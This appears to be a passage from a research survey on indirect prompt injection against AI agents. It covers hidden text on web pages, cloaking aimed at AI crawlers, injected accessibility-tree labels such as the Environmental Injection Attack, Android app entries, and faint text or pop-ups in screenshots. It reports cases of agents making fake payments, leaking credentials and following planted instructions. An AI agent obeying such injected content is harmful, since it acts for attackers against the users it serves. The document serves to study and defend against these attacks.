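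A more serious problem is that some views may not have contained all the injections. Plain text contains no headers, and the usual extraction tools also drop comments and most metadata. A snapshot may leave out elements that the browser does not display. The low rate for snapshots could therefore mean that models noticed the signs of hiding, or that they never received many of the injections. The 3.9% for plain text could likewise understate how often models followed the injections that remained after extraction. The study does not report how many of the 100 were present in each view. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in BrowseSafe++ by checking that every injection appeared in all four of their views.

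The comparison between plain text and HTML is more informative, because HTML keeps nearly all the text that extraction keeps and adds the markup around it. The HTML contained at least as many injections, yet models followed fewer of them. This supports the researchers' explanation, but HTML is also much longer, and a short instruction may have less influence among thousands of tokens of code. A better-controlled test would give the model the same plain text twice, once with the hidden passages labelled as hidden and once without labels.

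Khodayari and colleagues also recorded how often a model pointed out the injection without being asked. Models did so in about 16% of all runs, with a rate of 25.1% for the two closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and 4.8% for the three small ones. These figures probably understate what the models could recognise, since the task was only to summarise the page and a model could ignore an injection without mentioning it. GPT-5.4 is also several versions behind the current GPT-6.2 Astra.

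### What security companies found on live sites

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists visible text as the most common way of delivering injections, at 37.8%. HTML attributes accounted for 19.8% and suppressed display for 16.9%. In the Common Crawl study, by contrast, the 236 visible injections were 1.5% of the total, or 8% of those in page elements that the researchers could still check.

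Differences in method probably explain much of this gap. HTTP headers make up half of the Common Crawl dataset but are not among the delivery methods that Unit 42 lists. Unit 42 uses data from the company's own monitoring and focuses mainly on malicious sites, whereas much of the Common Crawl dataset consists of notices to scrapers. The two studies may also classify the same text differently. Two of Unit 42's examples are visible text in a page's footer, which a test based on the visible part of the window could count as hidden. Unit 42 reports percentages but no total number of pages, which makes the gap harder to interpret. Visible placements also dominate one dataset drawn from a production system, so the hidden majority on Common Crawl may not be typical of the attacks that agents encounter.

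About a quarter of the pages in Unit 42's data contained more than one injection. One page advertising a scam product contained 24 attempts, delivered in several ways, to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 points out that only one has to get past a security tool to reach the agent, which is true if the tool removes suspicious passages and passes on the rest. A detector that blocks the whole page has an easier task, because it needs to recognise only one of the 24. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an advertisement checker in actual use.

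Google researchers also used Common Crawl for a report published in April 2026. They searched for common injection phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote businesses, and text meant to keep AI agents away. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and some tried to delete files. Few were sophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the report gives no absolute numbers, so the increase may amount to only a few pages. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains in the same period and took this as a sign of organised tooling. That fits the heavy reuse of templates on Common Crawl.

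The clearest examples of attacks for profit are two sites described in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026). One posed as documentation for a software library and tried to make coding agents pay for a fake licence key. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to convince agents that it was the official site. Both used structured data as well as hidden text.

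Zscaler tested 26 models on each site, with no real money at risk. Four models made the payment: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake DeBank site when it also read other sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fake site when it read nothing else. No model accepted it when it also had the official site for comparison. A model may therefore be unable to judge whether a page's claims are true from the page's text alone, even if it receives all of that text.

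Zscaler suggests that some agents give structured data more weight than ordinary text, but in Writesonic's test, structured data reached none of the six assistants. The attackers did not have to rely on it, because the hidden page text made similar claims.

The field reports also overlap. A site selling running shoes appears both among Unit 42's examples and in Zscaler's list of sites connected to the payment scam, so adding up the cases would count some attackers twice. The payment scam relied only partly on hidden text, because its site also showed the payment options to human visitors. A filter that removed all hidden text would have left those options in place.

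## Why not remove everything a person cannot see?

Most injections found so far on the public web are in text that visitors can't see, so a filter that deleted this text before the model received the page would stop many of them. Khodayari and colleagues classed 87% of the injections they found as not visible, including those in places that browsers never display. On Saxton's council page, a filter would have removed the three instructions hidden by styling and left only the visible note. Filtering would do little harm when the agent needs only visible text, for example to summarise a news article.

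Other tasks need some of the hidden content. The filter must also work out what a person would see, which can change within seconds or from one visitor to the next.

### Hidden content on ordinary sites

HTTP Archive crawls 17 million sites a month and publishes an annual report on how the web is built. Two chapters of the latest edition, *Accessibility* (2025) and *SEO* (2025), measure several kinds of content that visitors normally don't see. W3Techs (2026), a survey of the technologies that websites use, adds a figure for link previews.

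| Content | Purpose | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Open Graph metadata | Supplies the text and picture for link previews | 70% of websites |
| Meta description | Summarises the page for search results | 67–68% of pages |
| Structured data | Describes the page to search engines | 50% of home pages |
| Elements marked as expandable | Open and close menus or panels | 38–40% of sites |
| Skip links | Let keyboard users jump past the menu | 24% of pages |
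| Text in common screen-reader-only styles | Gives screen-reader users extra context | 15–16% of pages |

The last figure comes from the 2024 edition, and HTTP Archive found it almost unchanged in 2025. It covers only a few common style names, so the true share is probably higher. All these percentages count sites or pages with at least one instance and don't measure how much of a page's text is hidden.

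A filter that treated aria-hidden elements as invisible would delete things that visitors can see. About 66% of sites use this attribute, which hides an element from screen readers but not from people looking at the screen. Developers often apply it to decorative or repeated items.

Some hidden content is useful to an agent. The median meta description is 40 words long, enough for a fair summary of a page. On the hypothetical kettle page, the delivery and return terms are in a collapsed menu, and a user might well ask about them. The labels an agent uses to identify what a button does can also be hidden text.

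A filter could hold back the menu's text until the agent opens the menu, as a person would have to. The agent would lose no information but would need an extra step for each menu. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual time for one step of a model's reasoning at 5 to 15 seconds. An agent comparing delivery terms at ten shops, with one menu to open at each, would spend roughly one to two and a half minutes more on reasoning.

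The method of hiding doesn't separate harmless text from harmful text either. Screen-reader-only styles typically move text off the screen, clip it or shrink its box to nothing, and some of the injections on Common Crawl used the same methods. Google's spam policies for web search list off-screen positioning as an example of abuse, but they also permit collapsible sections, slideshows, tooltips and text that only screen readers can reach, if it is meant to help their users. Under the policies, hidden text is abuse if the site placed it "solely to manipulate search engines". A filter can measure the position and size of text, but those measurements don't show why someone put it there.

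### Working out what a person would see

The innerText function is a quick way to leave out hidden text, but it omits only text whose styling turns off its display. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,703 invisible injections in page elements, and only 281 of them were hidden this way. The others relied on methods such as colour, size, position or overlap, and innerText would have returned most of them.

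Testing for those takes more work. The researchers' automated browser waited 30 seconds on each page for scripts to run before testing, and about 1.1% of the pages repeatedly timed out.

Rendering 1.2 billion addresses at 30 seconds each would take one browser more than 1,100 years. The researchers rendered only about 3,200 pages, on which a text search had already found an injection in a page element. At the same rate, that takes about 27 hours. A filter has no such shortlist because it has to handle injections that nobody has found yet.

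An agent that works in a browser avoids most of this extra work because its page is already rendered. Systems that fetch HTML without a browser, like three of the assistants in Writesonic's test, would have to start running scripts and applying styles just to identify which text to delete.

Even in a browser, it isn't obvious when to test whether text is visible, because scripts keep changing the text. On the median desktop home page, HTTP Archive counted 340 words in the HTML the server sent and 413 visible words after the scripts ran. About 26% of images load only when a visitor scrolls near them. The result also depends on the device, because many sites collapse sections on a phone that they show in full on a desktop.

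The filter also needs thresholds. Khodayari and colleagues used the recommended minimum contrast, but HTTP Archive found that only 31% of mobile sites meet it, so a filter with that threshold would delete readable text on most ordinary sites. A lower threshold would keep that text but also let through faint text that few visitors would notice. Text over a photograph has no single background colour to measure contrast against.

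Filtering by position raises a similar problem. Removing everything outside the browser window would delete most of a long article, so a useful filter has to distinguish text that a visitor can scroll to from text that scrolling would never reveal.

### Pages that change while an agent works

About a third of sites use live regions, parts of a page marked so that screen readers announce new text when it appears. Prices, stock levels and advertisements also change without a reload. A scan therefore captures the page at one moment, but the agent may act on the page several seconds later.

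Jiang and colleagues studied this delay. In their example from the Forbes home page, an advertisement loads shortly after the rest of the page and covers part of it. A person would notice, but an agent that chose its target before the advertisement appeared may click the advertisement instead.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Let $s_c$ be the state of the page when the agent observes it and $s_u$ its state when the agent acts. Let $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ be the element or value that action $a$ refers to in state $s$. The agent is vulnerable when

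$s_c \neq s_u$ and $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u)$

A page can change without meeting the second condition, for instance when a news ticker updates in a corner. Both conditions hold in the Forbes example, because the same click now applies to a different element.

The researchers tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases, nine on pages they had built and five on real websites. The layout changed in five cases, a value such as a price changed in seven, and a login code or human-verification test expired in two. All ten agents failed every case with a changed value or an expiry. Seven also failed every layout case. The other three failed none of the layout cases because they select an element by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen.

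These tests show that agents routinely act on an outdated version of the page. A detector's result can be outdated in the same way if it loads its own copy of the page a few seconds before the agent does. The tests deliberately excluded prompt injection, so they don't show how often an instruction that appears late would get past a detector.

Developers can close this gap when the model reads a page by scanning exactly what the model is about to receive. They have to repeat the scan at every step because each action brings a new observation. The gap remains when the model acts, because the click goes to the live page. Browsers offer no way to freeze a page while a model decides what to do, although Jiang and colleagues propose adding one.

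In the meantime, they recommend a check just before each action. Software records changes to the page while the model is reasoning. If the page has changed by the time the agent is ready to act, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested the check ten times on each of the 14 cases, using one agent that had failed them all, and it prevented every failure. Instructing the agent to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and cut the vulnerable period from about 10 seconds to 0.13. But it tries to ignore only purely cosmetic changes, so a refreshed advertisement can also stop the agent.

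### Pages that differ between visitors

Two visitors who open the same address at the same moment may also receive different pages. Shops show different prices and stock depending on the visitor's country, news sites choose stories based on reading history, and a webmail address shows each user a different inbox. A scanning service that isn't logged in can't check the page that a logged-in agent will read, unless the user shares a password or the agent sends the service a copy of the page.

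Sites once commonly sent different HTML to phones and desktop computers, and declared this with a header called "Vary: User-Agent". That header now appears on only about 1% of pages, according to HTTP Archive, because most sites send one version that adapts to the screen. A page that changes substantially with the visitor's browser is therefore more suspicious than it used to be, though a site can vary its pages without declaring it.

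Some sites deceive by showing different pages to different visitors, which is called cloaking. SPLX, an AI security company, tested a version aimed at AI systems by building a website for a fictional product designer. CyberScoop reports that human visitors saw a standard professional biography. AI crawlers, such as those used by ChatGPT and Perplexity, received a page full of negative comments about the designer.

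Removing invisible text doesn't help when a site sends the agent a different copy of the page, because every word in that copy can be visible. A person who opened the page to check would find nothing wrong. If the agent's copy contains negative comments instead of instructions, a detector that looks for commands could also miss them.

Cloaking requires a site to recognise agents. *A Whole New World* (2025), a paper on pages that only AI agents would see, argues that this is fairly easy because agents resemble one another much more than human visitors do. Two studies from 2026 support this. In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) recorded seven browsing agents and a group of people as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a test website. Browser characteristics were of limited use for telling apart agents that used the same kind of browser, but typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished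 the agents from people and from one another. Wang's classifier detected all seven agents, while the bot detection sold by Cloudflare detected one.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports 100% accuracy in separating agents, crawlers and people, using six agent frameworks. The work was meant to protect sites from indiscriminate scraping, a legitimate reason to identify agents. Both studies used the researchers' own websites and a small number of agents, so accuracy could be lower on a busy public site with unfamiliar visitors. Cloudflare's result also suggests that tools already in use are less capable than the researchers' methods.

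None of this shows how common cloaking against agents is, and the Common Crawl search could not have detected it.

### What search engines could do about hidden text

Search engines have dealt with hidden text and cloaking for decades. Spammers filled pages with popular search terms in white letters on a white background, which crawlers could read but visitors couldn't see. White-on-white text has now turned up in a US court filing, as Walsh (2026) notes in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*.

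Search engines dealt well with hidden text. In January 2023 the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable reported in a headline that Google ignores hidden text on a page. This is much the same remedy as the filter, and it suits a search engine, which can usually judge what a page is about from its visible text and doesn't have to open menus or press buttons to complete a user's task.

Cloaking was harder to detect. Baoning Wu of Lehigh University explained in a talk, reported in *Detecting Cloaking in Web Pages* (2006), that a search engine can't detect cloaking reliably from one copy of a page. It has to compare the copy that a browser receives with the copy that its crawler receives. *Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016), a study of ten cloaking services led by Google researchers, found that cloaking still hindered security crawlers. Detection is difficult partly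 because legitimate pages also differ between visitors, for reasons such as personalisation and location. Duan, Wang and Lee wrote in *Cloaker Catcher* (2017) that existing methods could not detect cloaking based on a visitor's network address.

*Eyes of a Human, Eyes of a Program* (Corbetta, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2015) explored detecting deception by comparing what a person and a program perceive on the same page. On this approach, hidden text is evidence, and a filter that deletes it without inspection destroys that evidence.

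Search engines had advantages that an agent lacks. They could revisit a suspicious page over several weeks and from different networks, whereas an agent usually opens it once and needs an answer within seconds. They could also lower a site's ranking or drop it from the results. That was a serious threat to a business that depends on search traffic, but someone who plants an instruction in a review on another company's shop has no ranking to lose. A search engine could also correct a mistaken ranking later, while an agent may already have sent a payment by the time the mistake is found.

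Repeat visits might still help against some injections. Khodayari and colleagues checked the Internet Archive for older copies of the Common Crawl pages. Among the pages with an archived copy, 93% already contained an injection three months earlier, and 66% did a year earlier. A shared list of pages known to contain injections could have warned agents about many of these.

However, these figures overstate how long a typical injection lasts. The researchers started with pages that had an injection in October 2025, and a sample taken at one moment is more likely to include long-lived injections than short-lived ones. Injections looked less stable after that date, as about a third of those in page elements were gone when the researchers returned. A list would also miss new pages, pages behind a login and pages that show crawlers a harmless version.

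### Content that can be scanned once

Emails and code repositories are easier to check for hidden instructions. An email's text stays the same after delivery, although the email may load images from elsewhere. A mail provider can scan the message before an agent opens it, take several minutes if necessary, and scan it again when a better detector becomes available. A commit, a saved set of changes in a repository, has an identifier calculated from its contents. Changing the contents produces a new identifier, so a scan result remains valid for the commit with the original identifier.

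The advantage doesn't extend to everything an agent reads outside a browser. A coding agent that installs the latest version of a library gets whatever the maintainers published last. A tool that reports the weather or a bank balance creates a new reply for each request, and each may be different. As with web pages, the detector has to scan each reply as it arrives.

Developers can also give web pages some of the stability of an email by saving a page, scanning the saved copy and letting the agent read only that. This works for research, but an agent that has to book a flight needs the live page. A fixed copy doesn't make an injection easier to recognise, either. PromptArmor missed nearly half of the malicious emails and messages in WAInjectBench, which were all fixed text.

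## What can the accessibility tree carry that the screen does not show?

Browsers build the accessibility tree for people who can't see the screen, so it includes text that the screen doesn't show. Many web agents work from this tree. An injection in a button's label can therefore reach an agent the same way as the labels it needs to navigate the page.

### How a browser builds the tree

The browser builds the accessibility tree from the DOM as a set of "accessible objects", leaving out much of the markup used only for layout. Each object gets a role, such as link, button or heading, which usually follows from the HTML tag. Most also get a short label, called a name, and some get a longer description. W3C (2018) published the rules for naming elements as a web standard in December 2018. *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (W3C, 2026) is a draft of the next version.

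To find the name, the browser tries several sources in a fixed order and stops at the first that supplies any text. Slightly simplified, the order is:

1. the text of other elements that the page designates as the label, even if those elements are hidden
2. a label written into the element's code for screen readers
3. HTML's own labels, such as an image's alt text or the caption of a form field
4. the text inside the element, if its role allows this
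5. a tooltip.

On the kettle page, the basket button contains only a picture, so its name, "Add kettle to basket", comes from the second source. If the button also displayed "Buy", its name would stay the same, because the text inside an element counts only when the earlier sources are empty. The tree can replace visible text as well as add to it. In the form Vardanyan examined, sighted users see an asterisk beside the caption "Total Weight (kg)", while the tree has the words "Required question" in place of the asterisk.

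Whether hidden text enters the tree depends on how the page hides it.

| How the page treats the text | On the screen | In the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off its display | no | no, unless another element uses it as a label |
| Marks it as hidden from screen readers | yes | no, unless another element uses it as a label |
| Makes it fully transparent | no | yes |
| Places it off the screen or behind another element | no | yes |

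Under these rules, the tree probably removes few of the hidden injections found on the public web. Only about a tenth of the invisible injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in page elements had their display turned off, and most of the other hiding methods don't keep text out of the tree.

The browser also reduces each name to a plain string of characters. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) prints a sample tree from a forum page, in which each line has a number, a role and a name, and links also have their address. The first two links let keyboard users jump to the main content and the sidebar. Many sites show such links only when a keyboard user reaches them, but nothing in the sample distinguishes them from the links to the home page and the wiki.

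### Why agents need the labels

The tree is much shorter than HTML and gives the model a simple way to act. Software numbers the elements, the model outputs a number, and the software clicks or types in the matching element. Vardanyan reports that these references are stable enough for short sequences of actions. An agent that works from a screenshot has to locate its target in the picture, and vision models often missed small targets, such as the 24-pixel day squares in a calendar.

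In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare administration tasks, agents generally did better with the accessibility tree than with screenshots alone. However, trees can omit information and are often unavailable outside a benchmark. This is partly why *OS-Omni* (2026), which tests agents on several operating systems, used screenshots for its main experiments.

A filter could delete every name that doesn't match text on the screen. On the kettle page, the agent would then receive a button with no name and would have to guess that it adds the kettle to the basket. Vardanyan describes a similar problem on sites whose developers never labelled their buttons, where the tree can hide important controls from the agent.

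Training a model to ignore every instruction in a page would cause problems too, because many useful labels are instructions, such as the label that shows which box on a form is for the postcode. *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about defenses that always rank the user's instructions above anything in the page. It also warns against deleting every transparent element, since many harmless ones start out transparent and then fade in.

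A more selective filter would keep only what the task requires. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Agent-E, an agent with such a filter, then changed it to pass every page element to the model and ran it on 100 attacks. The share of attacks it stopped while reading the page fell from 57% to 51%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* replaces untrusted text in the accessibility tree with variables, so the model receives the tree's structure but not the untrusted words directly. To do this, the software must identify which text is untrusted. On a forum, it could treat everything users write as untrusted. But if an attacker has altered the site's own code, any label might be false.

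### The Environmental Injection Attack

Liao and colleagues studied attacks that use altered site code. In their Environmental Injection Attack (EIA), a dishonest developer or a compromised software library adds an extra form field to a page. The whole field is transparent, but a short sentence in its text or screen-reader label identifies it to the agent as the right place for a piece of personal information, such as an email address.

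The researchers took 177 steps involving personal information from Mind2Web, a dataset of tasks on real websites. They used saved copies of the pages and made-up personal details. Their agent, SeeAct, first used a screenshot to describe its next action in words, then used both the screenshot and the HTML to choose the element to act on.

The often-quoted success rate of 70% is the highest of 72 results, one for each combination of three models, three kinds of injection and eight positions on the page. It came from GPT-4V, a 2023 model, with a field that imitated the genuine one. GPT-4V's average rates across the eight positions were 38% for imitation fields, 45% for new fields with the instruction in their text, and 44% for new fields with the instruction in their label, so a label worked about as well as ordinary text. The larger of two open LLaVA models followed the instruction less often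 in a label (22%) than in text (35%). Attacks of all three kinds rarely worked on the smaller one, but it also completed only 10% of the steps when there was no attack.

The screenshot limited what the invisible text could do. Liao and colleagues also tried to make the agent type the user's entire request into the false field, but this never worked while the field was transparent. SeeAct had already chosen what to type based on a screenshot that looked normal, so the hidden text could change only where the agent typed it. When the researchers made the field faintly visible, GPT-4V leaked the full request in up to 16% of cases.

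SeeAct received the injected text through HTML, so the study didn't strictly test the accessibility tree. But under W3C's rules, transparent fields and their labels also enter the tree, so an agent that worked from it would probably have received the same text.

A person might have noticed some of the altered pages, because a transparent field still takes up room and sometimes left an odd white gap. The researchers adjusted five pages until they looked almost identical to the originals, and the attack worked on four of them. They judged the likeness themselves and didn't test whether other people could spot the changes. After the attack, the agent usually continued with the task as normal, so its behaviour wouldn't have warned the user.

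The paper calls the attack hard to detect, but the only detection software it tested was VirusTotal, which checks files and websites for malware. VirusTotal flagged none of the pages, which is unsurprising because it looks for malicious code and the injections were ordinary sentences. Three versions of a system prompt that warned the agent about injections also made almost no difference, but that test measured whether the agent resisted the injections, not whether they could be detected.

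### A 2026 test with the same pages

Wu and colleagues adapted EIA's pages in November 2026 for a broader test. They combined six versions of open-source agent software, including SeeAct, with seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In 158 injection tasks, they placed the injected text in six kinds of locations, including screen-reader labels, but the paper does not report results for labels separately.

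The injections succeeded in 33.5% of cases, excluding tasks that the agent couldn't have completed anyway. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were no safer than the older GPT-4o, as all three had rates of about 36%. Rates varied more with the agent software, from 8% with Skyvern 1.0 to 49% with SeeAct. Two commercial systems, running Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, had rates of 17% and 14%. Most of these models date from 2025, and Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 recorded far fewer successes, though with different attacks.

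Some of the test pages contained a trap but no injected text. For example, a form for choosing courses might include a field for a credit card number, with no text telling the agent to fill it in. SeeAct fell for 50.0% of these traps and 49.4% of those with injected text. Wu and colleagues suggest that an explicit command sometimes makes a model more cautious, whereas an unexplained field looks like part of the task.

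This makes EIA's results harder to interpret, because the extra field may have caused some of the effect that the paper attributes to the sentence. If an agent will fill in a field without being told to, an attacker can leave out the sentence, and a detector that looks for instructions will find nothing.

### Optimised strings in the tree

*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) tested an agent that received the page only as an accessibility tree. The agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. An automated search repeatedly changed the injected strings to make one chosen action more likely. The search needs access to the model's internals, which an attacker wouldn't have for a closed model.

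The researchers made one string for each of five real websites and tested it with 200 different user instructions. The agent took the attacker's action at least 83% of the time on every site. In a separate test, they optimised a single string on eight login pages and tried it on 11 others. The agent gave away both the username and the password on three of the 11, and at least one of the two on six.

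The strings did not work on two other small models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The experiment therefore shows that text in the tree can control a particular agent, but it provides little evidence about agents that run on other models.

Johnson and colleagues say an attacker could conceal a string in a link's address or in transparent text, or hide it with style rules. They didn't test whether people would notice the string or a detector would flag it. Optimised strings often look like gibberish, which could make them easier to detect than EIA's plausible sentences.

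### Hidden text in Android apps

Android has its own accessibility tree, and many phone agents rely on it. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, August 2026) tested two such agents on real phones in 420 runs, with injections placed in nine kinds of content, such as notifications, calendar entries and web pages. One kind was visible only to the agent. An app displayed harmless text on the screen, while its accessibility tree had an extra entry with instructions to open the phone's settings and report the build number. The user had asked only for a summary of the visible text.

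| Agent | Model | Runs with hidden text | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 95% |
| MobileRun | Qwen3.6 35B | 20 | 65% |
| Mobile-Use | Gemma 4 31B | 5 | 80% |
| Mobile-Use | Qwen3.6 35B | 5 | 40% |

Hidden text was about as effective as visible text. On MobileRun, injections in web pages, calendar entries, notes and contacts succeeded in 70% to 95% of runs with Gemma and 60% to 90% with Qwen. Both models are recent but small enough to run on a single powerful computer, so the rates may not apply to the leading closed models.

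Half of the MobileRun runs also gave the agent a screenshot, in which the injected text did not appear, so the agent could have noticed the mismatch. The attack succeeded in 16 of 20 runs both with and without the screenshot. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) likewise found no significant difference on a calendar site, where attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 8.7% of runs with the tree alone and 10.5% with a screenshot added.

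A sighted user could not have seen the hidden entry, although someone using a screen reader might have heard it. The attack requires control of the app. *MobileProbe* (2026) points out that Android keeps apps separate, which largely prevents outsiders from adding invisible content to someone else's app.

### A misled agent and a missed injection

None of the four main studies above ran a prompt injection detector on the accessibility tree. The success rates they report measure how well the agents resist injected instructions. A detector reading the same tree might still flag a label that the agent obeys.

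A detector could also compare the tree with the screen. Deivasigamani and colleagues propose such a check but haven't tested it. It would have flagged the hidden entry in their app, but it would also flag the kettle page's basket button, whose label appears nowhere on the screen. The detector would still have to judge from the wording whether a label describes its element or is meant to redirect the agent.

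In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested a detector on text injected into the accessibility tree. Simple measurements, including how much longer the injection had made the input, separated attacked pages from clean ones better than the detector did.

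## What changes when the agent works from screenshots?

An agent that works only from screenshots doesn't receive screen-reader labels, code comments or fully transparent form fields, because the browser never draws them. It receives roughly what a sighted visitor would see. However, detection is harder because a screenshot contains only pixels, from which a detector has to work out whether the page contains words and what they mean.

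### From the page to the click

Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025), in *EnvInjection*, describe how the picture reaches the model. The browser turns the page's code into pixels. The computer then adjusts their colours for the monitor in use, and the agent captures the result. Most agents also resize the screenshot, to save memory or to fit the model's input. The open model Qwen2.5-VL, for example, rounds the width and height to the nearest multiple of 28 pixels. The agent's observation is therefore

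$o_t = r(M(I))$

where $I$ is the page's pixels as the browser produces them, $M$ is the colour adjustment and $r$ is the resizing.

The model responds with an action such as scrolling, typing or clicking at a point. To buy the kettle from the earlier example, it has to find the basket button in the picture and give its coordinates. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "computer-use agents" for agents that receive only screenshots and "browser-use agents" for those that also receive a numbered list of the elements they can click.

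Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) point out in *VPI-Bench* that attacks hidden in a page's HTML don't work on an agent that sees only screenshots. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web would therefore not have reached such an agent.

A screenshot can still include some text that people overlook. A browser draws tiny letters and pale text on a pale background, so both appear in the screenshot even if no visitor notices them. Text below the edge of the window appears in a screenshot once the agent scrolls down.

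### What a text scanner loses

A detector built for text can't scan a screenshot directly. A developer can either convert the screenshot's words to text with optical character recognition (OCR) and scan the output, or have a vision model judge the whole image. *SnapGuard* (2026) argues that the whole-image approach takes too much computing power and proposes a lighter detector that measures the image's visual properties and searches for wording that calls for an action. This detector ran eight times as fast as one based on GPT-4o.

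OCR output, like extracted plain text, can run together the words of a pop-up, a menu and a customer's review. OCR also depends on the letters being large enough to read. If the software shrinks a page from 8,000 pixels tall to 2,000, letters that were 16 pixels high become 4 pixels high, and small print becomes unreadable. Cutting the page into window-sized pieces keeps the letters legible, but the detector then has to check every piece, and a cut can split a sentence.

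Shrinking a screenshot can also reveal text. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues cite August 2025 work by the security company Trail of Bits on instructions that become visible only after software shrinks an image. A detector that scans the full-size screenshot could miss such an instruction even though the model receives it. The detector needs to scan the same resized image that the model receives, just as a text detector needs to scan the same view of the page.

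Vision models can read a page directly, but they vary widely in how well they detect hidden instructions. Chen and colleagues measured F1 scores from 34 to 79 for four general models on full-page screenshots, compared with 93 for a model trained for the task.

### Pop-ups, messages and emails

Many attacks on screenshot agents are plainly visible on the screen. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, November 2024) added pop-ups to 50 easy computer tasks from OSWorld and 72 easy web tasks from VisualWebArena. At steps where a pop-up was on the screen, agents clicked it 86% of the time, averaged across five models. For agents that received only screenshots, the rate ranged from 80% with Gemini 1.5 to 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

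These rates depend on assumptions that favor the attacker. By default, each pop-up included a summary of the user's request and the pop-up's position on the screen, details an outsider would often not know. GPT-4-Turbo's rate on screenshots fell from 93% to 11% when the position was left out, and to 54% when the pop-up contained a guess at the user's request instead of a summary. Clicking a pop-up also had no effect in the test software, so the study measured how easily agents were distracted, not whether harm followed.

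One variation suggests that a model can be less likely to act on text than on the same words in a picture. When Zhang, Yu and Yang replaced the summary with a fake virus warning, GPT-4-Turbo still clicked 90% of the time with screenshots alone. The rate was 58% when it also received the accessibility tree, which included the warning as text. The researchers suspect that safety training on text made the difference, but they didn't test this.

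VPI-Bench, published in June 2025, has 306 cases that use copies of five websites or services. The injections openly ask for harmful actions, such as sending out private files. An attack counts as successful only if at least two of three language models acting as judges find that the agent completed the harmful task, so a click alone is not enough. The table gives success rates for two versions of Claude. The computer-use versions worked from screenshots and could also control files and other programs.

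| Site | Injection | Sonnet 3.5, computer use | Sonnet 3.7, computer use | Sonnet 3.7, browser use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Pop-up | 4.4% | 31.7% | 100.0% |
| Booking.com | Pop-up | 12.2% | 36.7% | 98.3% |
| BBC | Pop-up | 0.0% | 16.7% | 96.5% |
| Messenger | Chat message | 51.3% | 46.2% | 16.7% |
| Email | Email | 44.9% | 37.2% | 36.7% |

On the three sites with pop-ups, Sonnet 3.7 was far safer in computer use than in browser use. This doesn't show that the screenshots made it safer, because Anthropic's computer-use software had its own defenses against injection, which the browser software lacked, and the two kinds of agent faced different test cases. The advantage also disappeared with emails and reversed with chat messages.

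Cao and colleagues also recorded how often the agents recognised an attack and refused to act, which is closer to detection. Sonnet 3.5 did so in 64.4% of cases on Booking.com and 66.5% on the BBC site, but both versions did so in fewer than 16% of email cases. Requests are ordinary in emails, but a pop-up asking for a private file is out of place on a news site. The user's task also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the harmful task in 96.7% of email cases when the user wanted replies written, and in 16.7% when the user wanted only a summary.

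The models in both studies are long outdated, and the attack success rates almost certainly no longer describe the leading commercial agents. Attacks on computer-use agents succeeded far less often in the public competition and in Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, both described earlier. Those tests used different attacks, so their results aren't directly comparable with the older figures.

The older rates didn't hold in a different test setting in 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet clicked nearly every pop-up in the 2024 study, but in VPI-Bench's computer-use tests it attempted the harmful task in at most 18% of cases with pop-ups. Differences in the pop-ups, the agent software and the definition of success could each explain part of that gap.

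### Text too faint to notice

On October 21, 2025, the browser company Brave published an attack on Perplexity's Comet, a browser that let users take a screenshot of a page and ask its assistant about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib report placing faint blue text on a yellow background inside an image. A person looking at the page would not notice the text, but Comet read it and followed the instructions in it, using the browser's tools on the attacker's behalf.

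Brave had reported the problem to Perplexity on October 1. Simon Willison noted in a blog post, also titled *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, that Brave's account left it unclear whether Perplexity had fixed it. Brave's report demonstrates the attack but gives no success rate. The attack required the user to take a screenshot, whereas a computer-use agent takes one at every step.

Comet isn't open source, so Chaikin and Sahib couldn't tell whether it used a separate OCR step or let the model read the image directly. Separate OCR turns the faint words into text that a detector can scan before it reaches the model. If the model reads the image directly, there is no such text, and the detector has to find the words in the image.

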